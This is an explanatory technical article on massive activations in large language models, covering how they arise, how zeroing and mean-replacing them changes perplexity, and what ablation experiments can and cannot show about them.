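# Zeroing and mean-replacing massive activations in language models: what the changes in perplexity show

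## What are massive activations, and what does perplexity measure?

Massive activations are a few extremely large numbers that appear inside many large language models while they process text. For every passage, the model computes millions of intermediate numbers. Most are smaller than 1, but perhaps two or four reach the hundreds or thousands. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and documented it in models of many sizes from several developers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as pervasive.

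Engineers care about massive activations because they are awkward to store. Compressing a model usually means storing its numbers in a coarse format with few bits, and one value in the thousands widens the range that the format has to cover. In Google's Gemma 3 models, some activations exceed 65,504, the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold, so computations in that format return infinities. Researchers who study how models work want to find out what massive activations do. In their standard experiment, they overwrite these activations partway through the computation and measure how much worse the model then predicts text, using a score called perplexity.

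### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A language model first cuts text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Its task is to give a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of d numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, d is 4,096. A text of T tokens therefore becomes a table with T rows and d columns, and this table is the hidden state. One number in it, at one token and one coordinate of that token's vector, is an activation. (The literature also calls coordinates "features", "channels" or "dimensions".)

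Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the hidden state through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. A layer does not replace the table it receives. It adds something to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and F_l stands for everything the layer computes. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the update is a sum, a number that one layer adds to the stream stays there through all the later layers unless one of them adds a number of opposite sign. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing the hidden state at any depth as the original token vectors plus the output of every step so far.

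Each layer has two steps, which *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) describes separately. The attention step comes first and moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens in the text, which add up to 1, and uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their results to the residual stream.

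Attention in these models is causal, which means a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the attention weight on every later token to zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on which token it is.

That fact matters for the BOS token, a fixed beginning-of-sequence symbol that the tokenizer may place before the text. When a BOS token comes first, its vector at each layer is the same for every text. Sun and colleagues left the BOS token out by default in their 2024 experiments. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) object that omitting it may not match how most models are trained and run, and they tested each model with and without the token.

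One more operation belongs to the background. Before a step reads a token's vector, it rescales a copy of it. LLaMA2 and many later models use a formula called RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of an older method, LayerNorm, that also subtracts the average:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x_1² + x_2² + … + x_d²) / d)

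The divisor RMS(x) is the root-mean-square size of the vector, and g_i is a multiplier that the model learns for each coordinate. Multiplying the whole vector by ten also multiplies the divisor by ten, so the output stays the same. But a single large coordinate shrinks the others. For example, if every g_i is 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, because its root-mean-square size is 1. Changing the last entry to 100 raises the divisor to about 50, so the output is roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). RMSNorm changes only the copy of the vector passed to the step, so very large values can persist in the residual stream despite repeated normalization.

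### How large they are and where they sit

Sun and colleagues (2024) count an activation as massive if its magnitude, meaning its absolute value, is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. They call this definition loose. Owen and colleagues tightened it into a test for a whole model, which has massive activations if its hidden states satisfy

max(|h|) > 100 and max(|h|) ≥ 1,000 × median(|h|)

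One hidden state in LLaMA2-7B illustrates how the two conditions work together. Its five largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and its median is 0.2. The largest is about 13,000 times the median, and the fourth is more than 2,000 times. The fifth exceeds 100 but is only about 785 times the median, and Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in this model. The tenth largest magnitude is 46 and the hundredth is 11. For a sentence of only ten tokens, a hidden state in this model contains about 40,000 activations.

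The four values lie in two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first period or newline. A text with neither a period nor a newline has only two massive activations, both at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a token whose vector contains massive activations a spike token. The coordinates stay the same from text to text within one model but differ between models. The positions of the spike tokens can shift with the wording, as the first period does. The table gives the values that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured in three models, without a BOS token.

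| Model | Coordinates | Spike tokens | Two largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 |

Like LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT have massive activations only at the first token, whatever that token is. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, as in Mixtral, spike tokens include punctuation and words that carry little meaning. Digits can also be spike tokens in LLaMA2-70B, but only in some contexts, such as dates.

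Massive activations tend to occur at words that carry little meaning, but there are exceptions. Owen and colleagues found them in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models at tokens such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". Across the models they examined, massive activations were few and confined to very few fixed coordinates.

Adding a BOS token can move massive activations. Oh and colleagues ran a sentence through Mistral-7B and found massive activations at the first period but none at the first word. When they put a BOS token at the start, the massive activations appeared there and no longer at the period. When they inserted the BOS token after the period instead, both tokens had them. In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, the locations do not change. Owen and colleagues observed massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with a BOS token, but none in any of the three without one. A claim that a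 model has massive activations is therefore incomplete without a description of how the input began.

Massive activations also typically appear in an early layer and last until near the end of the model. In LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until about layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the feed-forward step of layer 2 writes the large values into the residual stream, and the feed-forward step of layer 31 cancels them by adding values of matching size and opposite sign. The steps in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, shows the same pattern, with the values rising in layer 7 and falling in layers 35 and 36.

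It is less clear how sudden the rise is in general. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces it to one layer in models of different sizes and families. Sun, Canziani and colleagues allow for one or two early steps, and list two for Qwen2.5-7B. In Phi-2 and Meta's older OPT models, the large values build up gradually over many layers. In Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models, they keep rising through the layers where LLaMA2-7B's values level off. For models with an abrupt rise, Mao and colleagues trace the trigger to a single coordinate in the input of the feed-forward step. Massive activations appear in the output once that coordinate's value is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

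### Outlier features and attention sinks

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which model compression researchers described earlier. A massive activation is a single number at one token, whereas an outlier feature is a coordinate that is large at many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) count a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 25% of layers and more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 test sequences. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, but coordinate 1415 of LLaMA2-7B has a massive activation at only two tokens.

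A coordinate could in principle be an outlier feature and also hold a massive activation, with values of about 10 at hundreds of tokens and a value of 2,000 at one. Sun and colleagues (2024) found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none shared a coordinate with a massive activation. So the coordinates that hold massive activations are unremarkable at most tokens, at least by this criterion. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, use the terms "massive spikes" and "channel-wise outliers", and reconcile the conflicting terms of earlier papers in an appendix. They add that the distinction matters in practice because established compression methods handle the outliers well, by smoothing or rotating the vectors, but handle the spikes much less well.

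An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention weights from other tokens, regardless of its meaning. Spike tokens are usually also attention sinks, because their massive activations give them an unusual vector after normalization.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists. The model reads the text, and at each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company that hosts many open models, gives the definition:

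perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

Here t is the number of predicted tokens, and p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) is the probability the model assigned to token x_i given all the tokens before it.

Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. The perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

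Now suppose interference leaves the first two predictions unchanged but cuts the third probability from 1/8 to 1/1,000. The average rises to 2.996 nats, and perplexity rises fivefold to 20. Perplexity responds strongly to confident mistakes because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

A change in perplexity, expressed in nats, is the natural logarithm of the new value divided by the old. In the example, that is ln(20/4), or 1.61 nats. A 1% rise in perplexity is about 0.01 nat, a doubling is 0.69 nat, and a rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.72. Nats are better for comparing damage across models because perplexities after severe damage can have many digits, and the raw differences between them mean little.

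Uniform guessing is a useful reference point for perplexity. If a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V, the average negative log probability is ln V and the perplexity is V. LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000, which corresponds to an average loss of 10.4 nats per token. A model that puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens can have a perplexity that exceeds the vocabulary size by any factor.

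Perplexities from different models are hard to compare, even on the same text, because the score is an average over tokens and one model may split a word into three tokens where another uses one. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) avoids this by dividing the total loss by the number of words, which produces higher figures that can't be compared with token-level ones. Perplexity also depends on how evaluators divide long texts, since a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Tokens near the start of each piece have little context to help predict them. Hugging Face's example scores one GPT-2 model at 19.44 on a Wikipedia corpus when the pieces do not overlap, and at 16.44 when each new piece repeats half of the one before. These differences don't affect a comparison of the same model before and after someone overwrites a few of its activations,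 as long as everything else stays fixed.

### The three test corpora

Studies of massive activations usually report perplexity on WikiText, C4 and PG-19, which differ in style and in length.

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced it in two sizes, with about 2 million and 103 million tokens of training text. Both use the same 60 articles for testing, about 246,000 tokens. The text is clean, edited prose, and models tend to get their lowest perplexity of the three datasets on it. It is uncertain how much of WikiText has leaked into the training data of large models, which is a reason to be cautious about the absolute scores.

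C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that it contains 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. The largest source is Google's patent site, where some of the text is machine-translated. Wikipedia and news sites also rank high. The filters drop every line that does not end in a closing punctuation mark and every document with fewer than five sentences. LLaMA2-7B's second spike token is at the first period or newline, so almost any reasonably long C4 passage will contain both of the model's spike tokens.

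PG-19 contains 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919, 100 of which form the test set. The books average 69,000 words, too long for any model in the early experiments to process at once. LLaMA2-7B, for example, can take only 4,096 tokens, so each book has to be split into pieces. The first token of each piece is often in the middle of a sentence, but in LLaMA2-7B it acquires massive activations just as the opening word of the book does.

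## How is the experiment done, and what did it first find?

In 2021 and 2022, two groups removed unusually large values from language models and found that the models' predictions became much worse. In their 2024 experiment on massive activations, Sun and colleagues added a second condition, in which they replaced the values with their averages.

### Earlier experiments that only removed values

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied mainly BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Each layer of BERT ends with LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and then adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768.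 Setting their scaling factors and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 weights, but makes both coordinates zero at every token.

The model's loss on WikiText rose from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, a related model, changing 48 weights raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen coordinates instead gave losses of 2.31 for the first model and 2.00 for RoBERTa. The damaged RoBERTa filled the gap in "comedy, …, and horror" with "dinner", where the original text had "action". Large weights alone did not account for the damage, since disabling the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, together with their scaling factors, raised the loss only to 3.42.

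GPT-2 was more robust. Removing one coordinate from its large version raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers and had found that outlier features, the coordinates that are large at many tokens, made this difficult. They set these features to zero, at most seven per model, and passed the altered hidden states on through the model. Perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, equivalent to an increase in loss of about 1.9 to 2.4 nats. Zeroing seven random features raised perplexity by 0.1%. The researchers also measured attention in each layer separately, so that damage could not build up across layers. The largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average.

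Both groups altered far more numbers than the later experiment does. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in just six coordinates. There is some overlap with massive activations, however. Sun and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2023), who zeroed a normalization weight in LLaMA2-13B and saw performance collapse. That weight belongs to coordinate 2100, which also holds one of the model's massive activations.

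Neither group tried replacing the values with their averages, so their results have two possible explanations. The model may have needed the information the values carried about the particular text, or it may have needed only large numbers in those places. Mean replacement helps distinguish them because it keeps the numbers large while removing their variation from text to text.

### The protocol

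Sun and colleagues ran their experiment on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They did not retrain the models or change any weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the layer whose output first contains massive activations. This is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B.
2. Run the unmodified model on 100 sequences from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and calculate the average value of each massive activation, including its sign.
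3. Run the model on a test text up to the layer from step 1. In that layer's output, overwrite the massive activations, either all with zero or each with its average.
4. Pass the altered hidden state to the next layer and let the rest of the model run normally.
5. Measure perplexity on WikiText, C4 and PG-19, and accuracy on five sets of questions. Compare the results with those of the unmodified model.

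In the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B's spike tokens are "Summer" and the first period. Each has massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, so step 3 overwrites only four numbers in the hidden state. It still overwrites only four in a passage of 4,096 tokens, where the hidden state has about 16.8 million activations. In LLaMA2-13B, it overwrites two, both at the first token.

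Overwriting the massive activations once is enough. The middle layers add comparatively little to them, so zeroing them where they first appear also removes them from the middle of the model.

The researchers left out the BOS token, which makes mean replacement a more demanding test. A BOS token's massive activations are the same in every text, so replacing them with their averages changes nothing. Without a BOS token, the first token is the passage's first word or part of a word, and its massive activations can differ from text to text.

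Step 3 also requires locating the spike tokens in every test text. This is simple in LLaMA2-13B, but in LLaMA2-7B they include the first period or newline, whose position varies. Sun and colleagues write that they set the activations "manually", without describing how they located them in each text. According to Owen and colleagues, the original approach relied on token positions from one sentence, such as the one about summer and winter. If the experimenters applied those positions to every passage, they would have overwritten the first token but usually missed the first period, altering an ordinary token instead. This problem would not affect the LLaMA2-13B results.

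In their version of the experiment, Owen and colleagues first located massive activations in 100 RedPajama samples and split them into those at the first token and those at later tokens, because the two groups differ greatly in scale. They then located the massive activations in each test text and replaced each one with the average for its group. The pseudocode below follows this approach and keeps a separate average for each coordinate, since values in different coordinates can have opposite signs.

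```
# L    = layer whose output first contains massive activations
# mean = averages from 100 RedPajama sequences

for text in test_corpus:
    h = run layers 1 to L on text
    for (token, coord) in massive_activations(h):
        if mode == "zero":
            h[token, coord] = 0
        if mode == "mean":
            group = "first" if token == 0 else "later"
            h[token, coord] = mean[group, coord]
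    predictions = run the remaining layers on h
    total_loss += loss(predictions, text)

perplexity = exp(total_loss / number_of_predicted_tokens)
```

### How much the values vary

Before overwriting anything, Sun and colleagues measured how much massive activations vary across 100 sequences. For comparison, they also measured three other positions in the hidden state, with average magnitudes at the top 1%, the top 10% and the median. The table gives the mean and standard deviation at each position.

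| Position, by magnitude | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2556.8 ± 141.0 | −1277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the massive activations is about 5.5% of the mean in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. For the ordinary activations, it is nearly as large as the mean or larger. Sun and colleagues emphasize this contrast, but it arises partly because any value that averages close to zero has a large spread relative to its mean. In absolute terms, the massive activations vary more. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, while those of the ordinary activations are all below 1. So the massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their size. The measurements cover only two of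 the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Zeroing changes the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B by about 2,557, while mean replacement typically changes it by about 141, so the change from zeroing is about 18 times larger. In LLaMA2-13B, it is nearly 90 times larger.

### The results

Zeroing the massive activations ruined both models' performance, while setting them to their means made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues obtained the scores below, where lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

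| Model | Test | Unmodified | Zeroing | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | WikiText perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| | C4 perplexity | 7.85 | infinite | 7.86 |
| | PG-19 perplexity | 8.57 | infinite | 8.59 |
| | Mean accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | WikiText perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| | C4 perplexity | 7.22 | 5,526 | 7.22 |
| | PG-19 perplexity | 7.16 | 4,759 | 7.16 |
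| | Mean accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing two massive activations raised the loss by 7.07 nats on WikiText, 6.64 on C4 and 6.50 on PG-19. On WikiText, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token (1 divided by the perplexity) fell from about 20% to less than 0.02%. The damaged model still did better than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity of 32,000, but a model could do better than that just by favouring common tokens and ignoring the context.

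Sun and colleagues do not explain why the perplexity values for LLaMA2-7B are infinite. Mathematically, perplexity is infinite only if the model gives zero probability to a token that occurs, but a computer can also return infinity when a result is too large for its number format. In float16, this happens once the average loss passes about 11.1 nats. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with a BOS token in place, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.13 to 8,977, an increase in average loss of 7.47 nats. Their setup was different, but the result suggests that the damage to the 7B model may be about as severe as the damage to the 13B model.

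Accuracy supports this reading, because both zeroed models fell to nearly the same average, 36.75% and 37.50%. They were tested on five question sets (BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples in the prompt. The first three sets offer two possible answers per question and the two ARC sets usually offer four, so random guessing should score about 50% on three sets and 25% on two, an average of 40%. Both models did slightly worse than that. A broken model can score below chance if it keeps favouring one answer. In BoolQ, for instance, "yes" is correct more often than "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score below 50%. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

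Mean replacement raised perplexity most for LLaMA2-7B on PG-19, from 8.57 to 8.59. This is a rise of about 0.002 nat in log perplexity, and the rise on C4 was about 0.001 nat. The other four perplexities were unchanged to two decimal places, so any change in them was at most about 0.002 nat. For LLaMA2-13B on WikiText, zeroing therefore raised log perplexity at least 3,000 times as much as mean replacement did. Mean replacement lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points in LLaMA2-7B and 0.02 in LLaMA2-13B.

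As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations with average magnitudes close to the median, instead of massive ones. They report no drop in performance but give no figures. This shows that the harm depends on which activations are zeroed. The control doesn't separate the effect of location from the effect of the size of the change, because zeroing a median-sized activation changes it by only a few tenths, while zeroing a massive one changes it by hundreds or thousands.

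### What the researchers concluded

Sun and colleagues concluded that "massive activations act as fixed but important biases in LLMs". A bias here is the term b in y = Wx + b, a basic building block of neural networks in which x is the input, and W and b are fixed once training ends. The bias therefore contributes the same amount whatever the input is. In their view, massive activations do the same job even though the model computes them afresh for each text. They cite the zeroing result as evidence that these biases are important and the mean replacement result as evidence that they are fixed. They describe the values as constant and "input agnostic", which is a stronger claim than near-constancy and depends on how much an unchanged perplexity can prove. They found the same pattern in an image model, and Owen and colleagues later extended the experiment to many more language models, with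 less uniform results.

Sun and colleagues also used the idea of a stored bias to suggest why massive activations appear where they do. The first token is a convenient place to store a value that the model uses throughout the text, because every later token can attend to it. Periods and newlines carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors could lose less information than overwriting the vector of a word rich in meaning. The values may appear only after a few layers because the model must first process the spike tokens' own meaning and pass it to other tokens through attention. The researchers present these explanations as possibilities, and the overwriting experiment does not test them.

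## What can each replacement show in principle?

Sun and colleagues inferred from zeroing that massive activations are important, and from mean replacement that their values are fixed. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, because perplexity rises both when a replacement removes information about the text that the model needs and when it gives later layers a value that disrupts their computation.

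### Ablation and the loss gap

Researchers call this kind of experiment ablation. They pick a component of the model, which may be a single activation, an attention head or a whole layer, and replace its value while the model runs. They leave everything else alone, so the later steps compute with the replacement. The loss gap is the resulting rise in average loss:

Δ = loss with the component overwritten − loss of the unmodified model

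For massive activations, the component is a set of two or four numbers, and Δ is the change in perplexity expressed in nats.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that the loss gap should show how well the model could have done without the component. For the component to count as removed, its replacement must be statistically independent of the input, so that it contains no information about the text. They call such a replacement a total ablation. If two total ablations of the same component raise the loss by different amounts, the difference can't come from lost information, because both remove all of it.

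Four replacements meet the condition:

| Replacement | Value written | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Removes both the usual level of the value and its variation from text to text |
| Mean replacement | The average over a sample of texts | Keeps the usual level and removes the variation |
| Resample ablation | The value from another, randomly drawn text | Keeps the level and the spread, but breaks the link to the current text |
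| Optimal constant | The fixed value that gives the lowest average loss | Removes the variation with the least possible harm |

There is no formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step to lower the loss.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, emphasize that mean replacement and resample ablation delete only what varies across the sample of texts. Mean replacement can therefore test whether the model needs the variation in its massive activations, but not whether it needs their average level, which the replacement preserves.

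Zeroing removes the level but puts another specific value in its place, and Miller and colleagues repeat an earlier observation that the zero point is arbitrary. Training can make zero neutral, as when dropout sets random activations to zero and the model learns to handle zeros as missing values. But Li and Janson point out that retraining a model this way changes the model the researcher wanted to study.

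### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the harm from an overwrite into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later computation would have used. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the text as a different text or may clash with the rest of the hidden state. A clash produces a combination that never arose in training, so later activations can become incoherent.

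They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels and relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nat. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The same information is missing in both cases, so the loss above 0.69 nat comes from spoofing.

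Clashes are easy to create. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a two-dimensional hidden state whose natural values fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state with the second coordinate of another can produce a state 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is ordinary on its own. The paper also measures such departures in three common types of intervention on real models. Many are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Li and Janson similarly argue that nearly any overwrite creates a combination that would not occur naturally, and that it counts as spoofing only if the later computation reacts to it.

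### Why no replacement beats the best constant

Li and Janson prove that no replacement drawn independently of the input has a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant.

1. For any fixed value a, let g(a) be the average loss over all texts when the researcher sets the component to a in every text. Let a* be the value that makes g smallest, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
2. Take any random replacement. Suppose it equals a₁ with probability p₁, a₂ with probability p₂, and so on.
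3. The draw ignores the text, so the texts that receive a₁ are a fair sample of all texts, and their expected loss is g(a₁). The same holds for a₂ and every other value.
4. The overall average loss is therefore p₁g(a₁) + p₂g(a₂) + … This is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least g(a*), so it is at least g(a*) as well.
5. Subtract the unmodified model's loss from both sides. The loss gap of the random replacement is at least the gap of the optimal constant.

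Zeroing and mean replacement are the simplest cases, because they always insert the same value. All these replacements delete the same information, so any harm beyond what the optimal constant causes is spoofing. The harm from the optimal constant can still include some spoofing, because every available value may mislead the model a little.

The third step fails if the replacement depends on the text. In the extreme case, a researcher could "replace" each value with itself and find no harm. Li and Janson noticed a subtler case when they computed a separate mean for each token position. Only the longest prompt in their dataset reached the last position, so the "mean" there was just that prompt's own value. They pooled the later positions to fix this. The massive activation experiment avoids the problem because its averages come from separate RedPajama texts. In LLaMA2-7B, however, the replacement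 still depends partly on the text, because a researcher has to look at the text to decide which token to overwrite.

Li and Janson compare the altered model's predictions with those of the original model, so any change counts as harm and the gap can't be negative. The other group uses perplexity, which compares the predictions with the actual text. The proof works for both measures, since no step depends on what the loss compares. But unchanged perplexity is weaker evidence than unchanged predictions, because worse predictions on some tokens can cancel out better ones on others.

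### How much of the harm is spoofing

Li and Janson measured the loss gaps of all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the optimal constant's gap was 11.1% of the zeroing gap, 17.7% of the resampling gap and 33.0% of the mean replacement gap. Typically, then, spoofing accounted for about nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing and two-thirds of the harm from mean replacement.

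For massive activations, spoofing accounts for an even larger share of the zeroing gap. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing raised the loss on WikiText by 7.07 nats, while mean replacement raised it by at most about 0.002. The optimal constant gives a loss no higher than the mean does, so its gap is also at most about 0.002 nats. More than 99.9% of the zeroing gap is therefore spoofing. The loss on that text hardly depended on the part of the values that varies with the input.

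The size of the collapse therefore doesn't measure how much information the massive activations carry. For example, a BOS token's massive activations never vary, so zeroing them can do harm only by spoofing. When Li and Janson zeroed components in GPT-2, they put a fixed token at the start of every prompt and left its values alone, because those values likewise could not distinguish one input from another.

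Zeroing shows that the later layers depend on a value of roughly the usual size. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still repeats the original summary of massive activations as "fixed but important biases". The summary is fair if "important" means that the trained model breaks without these values, and "fixed" means that a constant can replace them with almost no increase in perplexity.

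### A toy example

A model can depend on a value that carries no information, and a nearly constant value can carry all the information the model needs. An example with invented numbers shows both. Suppose a unit outputs 100 + s, where s is +1 in texts about sport and −1 in texts about cooking, and half of the texts are about each. A later unit switches on if this output is above a threshold.

In model A, the threshold is 50, so the later unit is on for every text. The model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 when that unit is on and would give it 1/1,000 if the unit were off. The unmodified model's loss is 0.69 nats, which is a perplexity of 2. Zeroing the first unit switches the later one off and raises perplexity to 1,000. Setting the first unit to its mean of 100 changes nothing.

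In model B, the threshold is 100, so the later unit is on for sport and off for cooking. The next word is "goal" in the sport texts and "oven" in the cooking texts. The model gives "goal" a probability of 0.9 and "oven" 0.1 when the later unit is on, and the reverse when it is off. The unmodified model's loss is 0.11 nat. Replacing the activation with any constant leaves the later unit always on or always off, so the model gives the wrong word a probability of 0.9 in half of the texts.

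| Replacement | Loss gap in model A (nats) | Loss gap in model B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 6.21 | 1.10 |
| Mean replacement (100) | 0 | 1.10 |
| Resample ablation (99 or 101) | 0 | 1.10 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1.10 |

Zeroing does far more damage in model A, where the later unit doesn't use s, than in model B, where the prediction depends entirely on s. The first unit behaves identically in both models and varies by only 1% of its mean, about as much as the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-13B. So a small relative spread doesn't show that a value is uninformative in practice. Whether the variation matters depends on how the later computation uses the value, and mean replacement tests this directly.

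Model B also shows why the optimal constant's gap can overstate the effect of deletion. If the model gave each word a probability of 1/2 when the information was missing, its loss would rise by only 0.59 nat. No constant can produce that output, because the later unit is always either on or off. The remaining 0.51 nat of the gap is therefore due to spoofing.

The example also shows why zero is an arbitrary replacement value. If we subtract 100 from both the first unit's output in model A and the threshold, the unit outputs −1 or +1 and the threshold becomes −50. The model's predictions stay the same for every text, but the gap from zeroing the unit drops from 6.21 nats to 0. The gap from mean replacement is 0 in both versions.

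### The four possible outcomes

Zeroing and mean replacement can each be harmful or harmless, which gives four combinations.

| Zeroing | Mean replacement | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | On that text, the model needs neither the usual level nor the variation |
| Harmful | Harmless | The model needs a value near the usual level, but hardly needs the variation |
| Harmless | Harmful | The model hardly needs the variation, and the mean is a misleading value |
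| Harmful | Harmful | The model may need the variation, or both values may be misleading |

If replacing massive activations with either zero or their mean barely changes perplexity, the model hardly needs their variation. But this may be only because the same information is available elsewhere in the hidden state, so removing one copy doesn't raise perplexity.

#### When both are harmful

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports harm from both replacements. The researchers overwrote the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeroing and by 36.3% with mean replacement. This suggests that the model needs what these heads compute about each problem. But the best constant could do much less harm than either replacement, as it did for most components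 of GPT-2.

#### When the mean is worse than zero

Mean replacement is often milder than zeroing and is commonly treated that way, for example in *Beyond Importance* (2026), but it is not guaranteed to be milder. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared difference between outputs. With nonlinear steps such as thresholds, attention and normalization, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

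In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) overwrote more and more of each network's feature maps in 11-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. Feature maps are grids of numbers that respond to particular visual patterns. Accuracy fell significantly less when they used zeros than when they used means, so they used zeros for the rest of their experiments.

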